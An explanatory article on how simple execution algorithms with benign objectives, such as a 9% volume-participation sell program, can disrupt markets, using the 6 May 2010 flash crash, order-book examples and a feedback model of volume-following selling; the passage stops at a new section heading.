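# Execution Algorithms with Benign Objectives as Sources of Market Disruption

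## What does an execution algorithm do, and what makes its objective benign?

An execution algorithm is a computer program that carries out someone else's decision to buy or sell. When a pension fund or mutual fund decides to sell a large block of shares or futures, for example, the program splits the order into small ones and sends them to market under a set rule. Institutions use these programs because their orders are typically too large to trade all at once without moving the price too much, according to the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014). The staff distinguish execution algorithms from high-frequency trading, in which a firm trades very often by computer and holds only small positions for short times.

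Execution algorithms drew public attention after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices suddenly fell and recovered. Before the fall, one such algorithm was selling index futures for a fund that wanted to hedge shares it already owned. The fund had nothing to gain from a lower selling price. The way an electronic market matches buyers and sellers helps explain how such an ordinary job can disturb it.

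### The order book

An electronic exchange keeps a list of waiting orders for each asset, called the limit order book. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades immediately against the waiting orders. The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the best bid, the lowest among the sell orders is the best ask, and the difference between them is the spread. Orders with better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first.

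Take the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the index of 500 large US companies. One contract is worth 50 dollars times the index. Its price moves in steps of 0.25 index points, or 12.50 dollars a contract, according to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini trading in the days up to and including 6 May 2010. A small, invented book for it might look like this:

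| Price | Contracts waiting to buy | Contracts waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100.75 | | 300 |
| 1,100.50 | | 200 |
| 1,100.25 | | 100 |
| 1,100.00 | 120 | |
| 1,099.75 | 200 | |
| 1,099.50 | 250 | |
| 1,099.25 | 300 | |

Someone now sends a market order to sell 500 contracts. The first 120 sell at 1,100.00, the next 200 at 1,099.75, and the last 180 at 1,099.50, where bids for 70 contracts remain. The seller's average price is 1,099.72, which is 0.28 points below the initial best bid and costs the seller 7,000 dollars in total. For other traders, the best bid is now two steps lower and the spread has widened from one step to three.

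If the seller had instead placed a limit order at 1,099.75 or better, 320 contracts would have traded and the remaining 180 would have stayed in the book as the new best offer to sell. A limit order guarantees a minimum price but not that the whole order will trade.

Market depth is the quantity of buy or sell orders waiting at prices near the current one. Here the buy side holds 870 contracts within a point of the best bid. Liquidity is a broader notion, meaning how easily a trader can buy or sell a large quantity without moving the price much. It includes depth and also resiliency, which *Characterizing limit order books in call auctions of a stock market* (2024) defines as how quickly the price, and especially the spread, returns to its earlier value after a trade.

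### Splitting the order, and what it still costs

Traders split an order because of resiliency, the tendency of new orders to replace those already filled. A seller who sends 50 contracts takes less than half of the buy orders waiting at 1,100.00, and if new buy orders arrive before the next 50 go out, the price may barely move. Traders call the whole order the parent order and the pieces child orders.

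*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) uses rare data from a large brokerage firm, covering every parent and child order that passed through four of its standard algorithms between 2012 and 2016. The data include 2.3 million parent orders from 961 institutions. The average parent order was for $287,000 of one stock, though the median was only $17,000. On average, a parent order ran for 84 minutes, made up 4.8% of the trading volume in that time and produced 126 child orders, of which 38 traded. Fewer than one child order in 200 was a market order. Most were limit orders, and about two thirds of those waited at or behind the best price on their own side of the market instead of crossing the spread.

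Splitting an order reduces market impact, the price change caused by one's own trading, but does not eliminate it. Within ten seconds of an aggressively priced child order reaching the market, quoted prices had moved by about 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on average. They had moved by 0.84 basis points after a passive order, even though such an order might never trade.

How much impact a whole parent order has follows a surprisingly regular pattern, the square-root law:

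impact = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, give the example of an order for 25% of a day's volume in a stock with 2% daily volatility, meaning that its price typically moves 2% in a day. The expected impact is 2% times the square root of 0.25, or 1%. An order a quarter of that size would move the price by 0.5%, because impact rises steeply at first and then more slowly as order size grows.

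The evidence for the square root is strong. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) measured the exponent for every liquid stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years, using records that let them follow individual trading accounts. Across 2,299 data points, the exponent averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small bias in their estimator. The multiplier in front of the formula, which the simple version sets to 1, averaged 0.842. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports a multiplier of 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after a correction for bias, though that study had to reconstruct the parent orders from anonymous data. The 1% in the example is therefore a round figure and probably high.

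The formula also has limits that matter when explaining a crash. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that it fits well between roughly 0.1% and 10% of volume, so the 25% example is outside that range. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) restricts it to normal trading conditions and to orders that run neither too fast nor too slow. The formula also has no term for speed, so it gives the same answer whether an order takes twenty minutes or all day.

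Researchers disagree about why trading moves prices. One view is that orders carry information, and prices adjust to it. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, supports a mechanical origin instead. It finds that the price impact of single child orders already follows a square-root pattern and then fades at a regular rate. If that is right, a seller with no opinion about the price pushes it down much as a well-informed one does.

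### Four standard rules

Brokers offer a few ready-made rules for pacing child orders. Suppose a fund wants to sell 9,000 E-minis over a six-hour day in which about 100,000 contracts usually trade.

The simplest rule sells equal amounts at regular intervals. Traders call it TWAP, after the time-weighted average price. It sells 1,500 contracts an hour, or 25 a minute. It uses only the time and ignores how much others are trading, so the 25 contracts it sells in a quiet minute at midday push the price down more than the 25 it sells in a busier minute near the close.

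A VWAP algorithm corrects for this. VWAP, the volume-weighted average price, is the average price of the day's trades, weighted by size. The algorithm schedules its order so that its own average price comes close to VWAP. If 30% of volume normally falls in the last hour, it plans to sell 2,700 contracts then. Because the schedule relies on a forecast, the algorithm can sell too much at the wrong time on a day when volume departs from the usual pattern. The schedule also does not depend on the price level. Comparing the seller's average price with VWAP understates the damage, because the seller's own trades enter the average. A seller who took part in every trade of the day would match VWAP exactly, however far the price had fallen.

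A volume-participation algorithm trades in proportion to actual market volume instead of forecast volume, regardless of price or time. Its setting, the participation rate, is the share of total trading volume it aims to account for. At 9%, the fund's order finishes when the market has traded 100,000 contracts, whether that takes the usual six hours or two hours on a frantic day.

The participation rule assumes that busy markets can absorb more trading. This is roughly true on ordinary days. *The order book as a queueing system* (2013) finds that the book is generally deeper when the market is more active, a result it calls somewhat paradoxical because every market order removes depth. But the rule uses volume, which counts past trades, and doesn't check the depth that remains for the next seller.

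The fourth rule minimises implementation shortfall, the gap between the price when the order began and the average price the fund got. Beason and Wahal measure cost in nearly this way and find an average of 7.33 basis points, weighted by order size. Shortfall was first used to judge trades and later became a target for programs, which set their pace by weighing the impact of selling quickly against the risk that the price moves while they wait. In a survey of US equity investors by the research firm Greenwich (2021), these programs handled 20% of algorithmic volume by 2020 and ranked among the three most popular types, along with VWAP. This is the only one of the four rules that counts impact as a cost, but it estimates that impact from past trading and counts only the client's own cost, not the effect of the selling on other people's holdings.

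### Benign objectives and spoofing

An objective is benign here if it includes neither profiting from moving prices nor deceiving other traders. All four rules serve such objectives. A fund that is selling is even hurt when it pushes the price down, because it then receives less for its remaining contracts.

A spoofer, by contrast, places orders to mislead other traders. In the book above, a trader who wants to buy cheaply could place sell orders for 2,000 contracts at 1,100.50 without intending to sell any. Others would read them as a sign of heavy supply and lower their own prices. The spoofer would then buy at the lower price and cancel the sell orders. US law defines the offence by what the trader intends to do with the order. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, quotes the statute's wording as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel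 the bid or offer before execution". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd Frank Disruptive Trading Provisions CFTC Provides Final Interpretative Guidance* (2013) notes that the commission declined to also require an intent to manipulate the price.

Nearly every execution algorithm cancels orders, and doing so is not in itself an offence. In Beason and Wahal's data, about 88 of the 126 child orders behind an average parent order did not trade. But the fund would have been glad for any of them to trade.

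Concealment is a harder case for the definition. Beason and Wahal describe the whole point of a trading algorithm as trading with enough noise that others cannot infer the parent order from its child orders, and about a quarter of the child orders in their sample never appeared on public feeds. A strict critic could call that deception too. But traders and regulators distinguish withholding information from planting false information. Each child order is a real offer to trade at the stated price, while a spoofer's order is not. "Benign" here means only that the objective does not involve planting false information, so a fund with a benign objective can still be careless.

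### Goal, rule and action channel

A participation algorithm repeats a short loop until it has sold the total. At each interval, it reads the recent trading volume, multiplies it by the participation rate and sends orders for that many contracts. It does not forecast, compare alternatives or score its own results. Any optimising happens earlier, when a person picks the rule. At Citigroup's London business, for example, traders could choose an execution strategy such as VWAP in the order system before the order went to the algorithm, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). In the 2010 case, the trader took the rule from a pull-down menu, the trade publication Financial Planning reported.

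The fund's goal is something like "sell 9,000 contracts at a decent price". The algorithm's rule, to sell at 9% of trading volume, stands in for that goal and works well enough on most days. But the rule doesn't check the price, so the algorithm keeps selling even when following volume no longer gets a decent price.

The action channel is the set of actions a system can take on the world, with their permitted size and speed. An execution algorithm can send and cancel orders in certain markets, in one direction, up to a total. Clients can narrow the channel. In Beason and Wahal's sample, many institutions set a price beyond which the algorithm could not trade, or a ceiling on its share of volume. If the 9% seller were limited to 50 contracts a minute, its goal and rule would stay the same, but it could do far less damage to the order book in a turbulent fifteen minutes.

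The E-mini's matching system ranks orders by price and then by time of arrival, and the exchange does not publish who sent them. A sell order from a fund that is hedging therefore uses up the same bids as an identical order from someone hoping for a crash.

The effect also spreads beyond the market where the orders arrive. Market coupling is the set of links through which trading in one market changes prices and behaviour in others. The strongest link here is cross-market arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling a near-equivalent where it is expensive. If heavy selling takes the E-mini down to 1,095 while the underlying shares still stand at the equivalent of 1,100, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the shares and keep most of the difference. This trading brings the two prices back together, partly by pushing the shares down. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner,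 described the 2010 episode this way in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement made the day after the official findings came out. In his account, the selling started in one market, arbitrageurs moved on to other venues, and the disruption was widespread within minutes.

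## What happened on 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell almost 600 points in about five minutes, leaving it nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close. It regained almost 600 points in the following minutes, according to a speech by SEC chairman Mary Schapiro on the first anniversary (SEC, 2011). Some individual shares fell much further than the index and briefly traded at one cent.

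CFTC and SEC staff reconstructed the day from trading records and interviews with trading firms. On 18 May, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) reported that they had found no evidence of a mistyped order, computer hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out. Their full account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), is dated 30 September and is the official one.

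The staff give all times in Eastern time, but CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, wrote its account in Central time, one hour earlier. In the published version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues quote the staff's sentence about the start of the sale at 2:32 p.m. and mistakenly add the label "CT", for Central. The sale began at 2:32 p.m. Eastern, or 1:32 p.m. Central.

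### The market before the sale

Investors were already nervous that morning. Schapiro (2010) told the Senate Banking Committee two weeks later that they had been worried about Greece's finances, the election in the United Kingdom and an upcoming US jobs report, and that the Dow was down 161 points, about 1.5%, by 2:00 p.m. The cost of insuring against a Greek default had also risen. In their preliminary report, the staff called this a significant but not extraordinary down day.

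Conditions worsened over the next half hour. By 2:30 the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the VIX, which uses option prices to measure expected movement in the S&P 500 over the next 30 days, had risen 22.5% since the opening. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had fallen 55%, from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion, leaving much less demand to absorb a large sale of futures.

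Slides that CFTC and SEC (2010) staff presented later in May give the fall from the previous day's close at three moments:

| Time | S&P 500 index | Largest fund tracking the S&P 500 | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | −1.78% | −1.81% | −1.51% |
| 2:40 p.m. | −4.35% | −4.45% | −3.91% |
| 2:45–2:47 p.m. | −8.58% | −10.12% | −9.16% |

Accounts of the crash, including the opening of the September report, often describe the main indices as "already down over 4%" when they plunged. That is accurate for the start of the steepest part of the fall, as the E-mini was down 4.43% at 2:40. But the sell program had been running for eight minutes by then. When it started, the market was down closer to 3%, and some of the decline to 4% happened while the program was selling.

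### The sale and its instructions

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. It wanted to protect the shares it owned against a further fall without selling them. The seller of an E-mini gains 50 dollars for each point the index drops, so gains on the futures would offset losses on the shares.

Hedging of this kind was routine, and CFTC and SEC staff noted in May that the same company and others had done it on a similar scale before. But this sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of 2010, and only two other one-day sell programs in the previous twelve months had been as large or larger.

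A seller with an order this big can give it to an intermediary, who either finds buyers for the whole block or manages the selling. Its own traders can also enter orders by hand, or it can use an execution algorithm, which may take price, time or volume into account. According to CFTC and SEC staff, the seller is choosing how much human judgement to use in carrying out the trade.

The company chose one of the simplest kinds of algorithm. It targeted sales of 9% of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", until it had sold 75,000. The company set no price below which selling should stop and no minimum time over which to spread the order.

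The seller had also run one of the two comparable programs in the previous year. For that sale, it combined orders entered by hand over the course of the day with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the same number took about 20 minutes, or roughly 3,750 contracts a minute, compared with fewer than 250 in the earlier sale.

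The comparison is imperfect because trading was very heavy on 6 May, and a rule that follows volume finishes sooner on a busy day. Still, the company knew a slower way to sell this many contracts, because it had already used one.

Between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m., about 250 firms processed E-mini trades for thousands of accounts. To find the seller, the CFTC's staff examined the ten accounts with the largest net purchases and the ten with the largest net sales. Nearly all of these had both bought and sold during the hour. The seller's account had only sell orders, which ran from about 2:32 to about 2:51 and made up an average of 9% of the volume during that time.

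The staff did not name this trader, because the US law on futures trading generally forbids them to disclose such information. Reuters identified the seller from internal CME documents as the money manager Waddell & Reed Financial, and repeated the name in *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* when the September report came out. *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (Barr, 2010), published in Fortune on 14 May, carried Waddell & Reed's reply that it had only been hedging against falling share values. In October the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed the name but had so far avoided saying whether the trade might lead to an investigation or a penalty.

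### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

At first the market absorbed the selling. Some of the contracts went to high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries, and some to what the staff call fundamental buyers, investors who wanted to hold the position rather than trade out of it within minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the rest and sold a matching amount of shares or funds.

The high-frequency traders soon held about 3,300 more contracts than they had started with, near the limit of what such firms usually carry. On 6 May, 16 high-frequency accounts traded more than 1.4 million E-minis, almost a third of the day's volume, but their combined position rarely exceeded 3,000 contracts long or short. Holding many contracts in a falling market exposes these firms to losses.

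Between 2:41 and 2:44 they therefore sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, with orders that traded at once against waiting bids. They were now competing with the sell program for the same buyers, and the E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

The high-frequency traders were also buying and reselling contracts. Over the same four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of all trading, but reduced their holdings by only 2,000. Because the sell program followed volume, the extra trading led it to send more orders before buyers who would hold the contracts had absorbed the earlier ones.

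The fall was fastest after 2:45. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff compared this to a game of hot potato, with the same positions passing back and forth between firms. In those 15 seconds the price dropped another 1.7% to its low for the day, 1,056 points.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. Since 2:32 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of about 2,700 a minute. At that pace, it alone would have used up the remaining buy orders in under 25 seconds if no new ones had arrived.

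Other investors were selling too. From 2:32 to 2:45, fundamental sellers as a group, including the mutual fund company, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, about 15 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. Fundamental buyers bought about 50,000, about 10 times the usual amount. This left some 30,000 contracts with traders who did not want to keep them. High-frequency traders held a few thousand at most, and most of the rest had to go to other intermediaries and to arbitrageurs.

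### The pause and the recovery

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The CME built it to keep a price move from triggering a chain of stop orders that would push the price much further. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and new buy orders arrived. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini had recovered from the sudden fall.

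The sell program kept running as prices began to rebound, selling its remaining 40,000 or so contracts between 2:45 and about 2:51, more than it had sold on the way down. Other investors also kept selling. From 2:45 to 3:08, fundamental sellers sold over 110,000 contracts net, about 10 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. This time, fundamental buyers bought over 110,000 contracts net, so the contracts went to investors willing to hold them.

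This pattern makes it harder to say how much of the fall to blame on the program, and economists still disagree about it. CFTC commissioner Chilton said the day after the report's date that there was "no one culprit". He described a market that had been skittish all day, was running short of buyers by mid-afternoon, and went into shock when one institution's program began to sell.

### How the fall reached shares and funds

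The staff describe two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and the other in individual shares and funds. Arbitrage connected them. The E-mini's closest equivalent in the share market is SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index of 500 companies. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of assets, and its shares trade all day on a stock exchange. One share of SPY is worth about a tenth of the index, so one E-mini, which is worth 50 times the index, corresponds to about 500 SPY shares.

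An arbitrageur who bought one E-mini as its price fell would sell about 500 SPY shares against it, so buying in the E-mini led to an equal amount of selling in SPY. The trading firms that the staff interviewed said they did this on 6 May, selling SPY, baskets of individual shares or other index products against the futures they bought. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-mini fell more than 5% and SPY more than 6%.

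SPY lost a smaller share of its depth than the E-mini did. At 2:45:28, buy orders for about 600,000 SPY shares were waiting, about a quarter of the depth at the start of the day, while the E-mini had less than a hundredth of its depth left. The SPY orders were equivalent to 1,200 E-minis, and in absolute terms the two books were by then about equally thin.

Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares then stopped doing so. Their trading systems were built to pause when prices moved beyond set limits, and the fall in the index triggered many of these pauses at about 2:45. People at the firms then had to decide whether to restart. They told the staff that they had worried about whether the prices on their screens were real, how much money they had already lost, and whether their systems could handle the flood of orders. Some feared that there had been a disaster they had not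 yet heard about, since prices were falling in so many markets at once.

They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel trades. If a firm bought a share at a very low price and then sold or hedged it, one of the two trades could be cancelled while the other stood. Cancellations protect some investors after a crash, but the prospect of them gave others a reason not to buy during it.

After weighing these risks, some firms offered to trade at worse prices or in smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. A few went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Firms that usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings instead sent most of those orders to the public exchanges, where they competed with other orders for the few remaining buyers.

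Many of those small orders were stop-loss orders. An investor who owns a share trading at 40 dollars might tell a broker to sell if the price falls to 36, to limit the loss or protect an earlier gain. When the share trades at 36, the instruction becomes a market order, which accepts whatever price is available. In a normal market that might be 35.98. If most of the bids have gone, the order may sell at 33, which can trigger another investor's stop at 34, and that order then sells for even less. In May the CFTC and SEC staff were investigating whether such chains had caused the largest falls. In September they reported that stop-loss orders were among the sell orders that met too few buyers and pushed individual prices down further.

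Market makers, the firms that undertake to keep buying and selling a share, had to show both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could satisfy this rule with stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent and an offer of about 100,000 dollars, which it never expected to be used. On 6 May, market orders reached stub quotes where no real quotes were left, and some shares sold for a penny and others for 100,000 dollars.

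Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares and must later buy them back, appear to have made most of these sales, rather than frightened owners. In the cancelled trades that the staff had examined by May, short sales made up about 70% of sales to stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes.

Some individual shares kept falling while index futures recovered. According to CME Group, 3M reached its low of 67.98 dollars at 2:45:47, 14 seconds after E-mini trading resumed. Procter & Gamble reached 39.37 dollars at 2:47:15, and the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes into the futures rally.

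CME Group blamed this partly on the New York Stock Exchange, which slows trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. Orders for these shares went instead to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. CME Group had an obvious interest in drawing attention to the share market, but the timestamps support its point that shares were still falling after futures had begun to recover. In May, the regulators' staff recorded that some people thought the slowdowns had drained buyers from the market, while others thought they had given buyers time to arrive.

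Exchange-traded funds fared worst as a group, making up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. The staff considered several possible reasons. Market makers in a fund rely on hedging with the shares it holds, and may stop quoting when they cannot hedge. Institutions use the funds to get out of the whole market quickly, which would have concentrated selling there. Small investors also had stop-loss orders on the funds. Funds that track bond indices generally avoided severe falls, which suggests that the trouble came from the share market rather than from exchange-traded funds in general.

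About 86% of securities hit a low for the day that was less than 10% away from their 2:40 p.m. price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 2 billion shares traded for more than $56 billion, and over 98% of them traded within 10% of the 2:40 price. But in the same 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level, and many of these came from small investors' orders.

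### Cancelled trades and lasting losses

After the market closed, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, agreed to cancel all trades that were 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. Someone who had sold Accenture shares for a cent each got them back, and the buyer was refunded. Firms that had sold short to stub quotes also avoided having to buy back shares at normal prices after selling them for almost nothing.

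Investors who sold at less extreme prices got no such help. For a share that stood at 50 dollars at 2:40, the rule cancelled a sale at 20 but not one at 21. Procter & Gamble fell from about 60 dollars before the plunge to a low of 39.37, a drop of roughly a third and well short of the threshold. Sales at that low therefore stood, so the sellers took the loss and the buyers had a large gain within minutes.

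Schapiro told Marketplace (2011) that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices than the cancellations covered. Her interviewer mentioned listeners whose stop-loss orders had sold their shares during the fall and who then faced large tax bills. Such a sale gives up the shares at a poor price and, if the owner had bought them for much less years before, also makes the remaining gain taxable at once.

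The Dow closed down 347 points, about 3%, according to the Los Angeles Times, so those who had not sold during those minutes ended with a loss typical of a bad day. ICI's *SEC Chairman* (2011), a summary by the trade association of US investment funds, quotes Schapiro as saying that 6 May was a "very profitable day" for high-frequency firms. She said that they accounted for half of market volume and had been net sellers, taking liquidity instead of supplying it.

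## How can a rule that follows volume sell faster into a falling market?

A rule that sells a fixed share of volume sells faster whenever other people trade more. In a sharp fall they usually do, because worried holders sell, bargain hunters buy, and intermediaries try to get rid of what they have just bought. The rule's own sales add to this trading and can prompt more of it, so it partly follows volume it has caused. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) treats this as the main lesson of the official report. In its summary, the first sales raised volume, the algorithm sold faster in response, and this positive feedback produced the crash.

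### Volume and the room to absorb a sale

The rule is based on the assumption that a busy market can absorb more selling. That holds when volume rises because many investors want to buy and keep the contracts, but volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. Suppose the program sells one contract to a high-frequency trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, who sells it to a pension fund that keeps it. The market has absorbed one contract but recorded four trades. A 9% rule counts all four, so it sends 0.36 of a contract in the next minute instead of 0.09.

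Kirilenko and colleagues published the purchases and sales of each type of trader from 2:32:00 to 2:45:28, which show how much of the volume was resale:

| Type of trader | Bought | Sold | Bought minus sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 153,804 | 152,436 | 1,368 |
| Market makers | 33,694 | 32,489 | 1,205 |
| Opportunistic traders | 221,236 | 189,790 | 31,446 |
| Fundamental buyers | 78,359 | 28,694 | 49,665 |
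| Fundamental sellers | 10,502 | 94,101 | −83,599 |
| Small traders | 947 | 1,032 | −85 |
| All | 498,542 | 498,542 | 0 |

Market makers here are firms that trade like the high-frequency group but much less often. Opportunistic traders are a mixed group that includes the arbitrageurs. Nearly 500,000 contracts traded, but the buying groups added only about 84,000 to their holdings, or one for every six traded. Opportunistic traders resold 86% of what they bought, so the high-frequency firms were not the only ones passing contracts on.

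Resale on this scale is normal. In the same minutes of the previous three days, the market traded about 11 contracts for each one that a group of traders kept, a higher ratio than during the crash. On 6 May total volume was eight times as large, but the intermediaries' willingness to hold contracts did not change. In the published version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues find that the combined position of high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. On 6 May the 9% seller sold 35,000 contracts in those 13 minutes. If the market had traded at its usual pace of about 4,600 contracts a minute, it would have sold some 5,600, which the intermediaries could just about have carried until other buyers arrived.

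Some trades give no information about demand. Kirilenko and colleagues counted "scratched" trades, in which a trader buys and sells at the same price within the same second. High-frequency traders scratched 4.3% of their trades on 6 May, up from 2.8% on the three days before, and market makers scratched 5.5%, up from 2.5%.

Fast firms can also add a trade to a sale that would have happened anyway. Suppose buy orders for 100 contracts remain at the best bid of 1,000.00 and a large seller is about to sell to them. A fast firm sells 100 contracts to those bidders first and immediately bids for 100 at 999.75. The seller then has to sell to the firm at 999.75, so the firm makes 1,250 dollars and volume is 200 contracts instead of 100. On 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders did 55% of the aggressive selling of the last 100 contracts at the old price before it fell, compared with 34% of aggressive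 selling overall. On 6 May the gap was smaller, at 39% and 26%.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration and leaves out most of what happens in a real market. Let V(t) be the number of contracts traded in minute t, and let p be the participation rate. The algorithm sells p times the previous minute's volume, or p V(t−1). Each contract it sells generates m contracts of trading, counting the sale itself. In the example with three high-frequency traders and a pension fund, m is 4. All other trading is a constant B. Then

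V(t) = B + p m V(t−1)

If p m is below 1, volume settles at a constant level V. Setting V(t) and V(t−1) both equal to V gives V = B / (1 − p m).

Each contract the algorithm sells now causes it to sell p m more a minute later. At p = 0.09 and m = 5, that is 0.45 contracts, which lead to about 0.2 the minute after, then about 0.09, and so on toward zero. If p m is above 1, each round of selling is larger than the one before and volume grows without limit. For a 9% rule, this happens when m is above 1/0.09, or about 11.1.

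Suppose other trading is 20,000 contracts a minute and the order is for 75,000:

| m | Volume settles at (per minute) | Algorithm sells (per minute) | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 2,000 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 36,400 | 3,300 | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 200,000 | 18,000 | 10 minutes |

With m at 5, the algorithm sells 1,800 contracts in the first minute, 2,610 in the second and about 2,980 in the third, and after that it barely speeds up. With m at 10, it sells 1,800, then 3,420, then 4,880, and is selling nearly 12,000 a minute when the order runs out, so it never reaches the 18,000 in the table. Because the loop stops when the order is finished, crossing the threshold also makes less difference than it sounds. At m = 12, where volume would in theory grow for ever, the order would be finished in about eight minutes, only two minutes sooner than at m = 10.

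The model has no price or order book. In a real fall, a lower price may attract investors who keep what they buy, which shortens the chain of resale and reduces m. A thinning book may lengthen the chain and raise m, as intermediaries become keener to pass contracts on. B would also change, because falling prices make other people trade. So the model can show how a volume rule could speed up its own selling, but not how far the price would fall as a result.

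### How strong was the loop on 6 May?

In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides on his study with Kirilenko, Kyle concludes that the surge in hot-potato trading made the 9% program sell faster and "probably" increased its temporary effect on the price. The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much faster it sold.

From 2:32 to the halt, about 437,000 more contracts traded than in the same minutes of the previous three days. Fundamental sellers, the group that includes the fund, sold about 86,000 more than usual, so 5.1 extra contracts traded for each extra contract they sold. In the rebound, from the end of the halt to 3:08, the ratio was 4.9.

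Kirilenko and colleagues give a much higher figure, a 14-fold increase in volume relative to the size of the sell program. This matches the extra volume over the full 36 minutes divided by the program's 75,000 contracts. A multiplier of 14 is above the model's threshold, while 5 is well below it. The difference comes from other investors' selling. The program made only 35,000 of the 94,000 sales by fundamental sellers during the fall, but the figure of 14 includes the trading that followed all of them. It would be the right multiplier for the program only if the program had also caused the others to sell.

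With a multiplier of about 5, the program's sales would account for some 13,000 of the 37,000 contracts that traded in an average minute of the fall. The other 24,000 or so would already have been five times the usual volume. On this estimate, the loop raised volume by a little over half, and most of the surge came from other trading. Both 5 and 14 are averages, however, and m could have been far higher for a few seconds, as it probably was during the hot-potato trading just before the halt.

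### Faster in the rebound than in the fall

The program sold its last 40,000 contracts in six or seven minutes, at roughly 6,000 a minute. That is more than twice its pace of 2,700 a minute while prices were falling, and prices were recovering for most of those minutes.

The rule did speed up, but it sold fastest while the price was rising, because investors who wanted to hold the contracts had arrived by then. This does not fit well with the account in which ever faster selling drives the price ever lower. A rule that ignores price follows volume whether the price is rising or falling. It sells quickly into a falling market only because volume tends to rise when prices fall, and how much harm that does depends on who is buying.

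The program's share of trading is harder to determine. Its target was 9%, but the CFTC and SEC staff reported that high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, or "over 33%" of the total. If that figure is right, about 420,000 contracts changed hands in those four minutes. At 9%, the program would have sold about 38,000 of them, but it sold only 35,000 during the entire decline.

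The 140,000 probably counts purchases and sales together. Counted that way, high-frequency traders bought and sold 306,000 contracts between 2:32 and the halt, which is 31% of the market's purchases and sales combined. If the 33% was calculated the same way, about 210,000 contracts changed hands from 2:41 to 2:44, or 53,000 a minute, compared with about 30,000 a minute in the rest of the fall. A program keeping to 9% of volume would have sold about 19,000 contracts in those four minutes, leaving 16,000 for the other nine and a half. It would then have sold about 4,800 a minute in the busy period, nearly three times its pace of 1,700 a minute in the rest of the fall, which fits the feedback account.

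Even with this correction, the program was below its target while the market was falling, when its 35,000 contracts were 7% of the 498,542 traded. If it averaged 9% over the whole run, total volume was about 830,000 contracts. About 335,000 of those would have traded in the minutes after the halt, and the program's share of them would have been about 12%.

Part of the reason is that the rule targeted 9% of the previous minute's volume, which is less than 9% of the current minute's when volume is rising and more when it is falling. But this delay could explain the whole shortfall only if volume in the last minute before the halt was about 110,000 contracts higher than in the minute before the program started. Trading reached that pace in the final 15 seconds but probably did not sustain it for a full minute.

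The kind of order the program used may explain the rest. The data firm Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) studied the seller's own trading and, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. A limit order to sell that is waiting above the market price trades only if buyers push the price up to it. If many of the program's orders were waiting like this, it would have fallen behind its target as the price dropped and could have caught up in the rebound, though the totals alone can't confirm this.

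### Other loops in the same minutes

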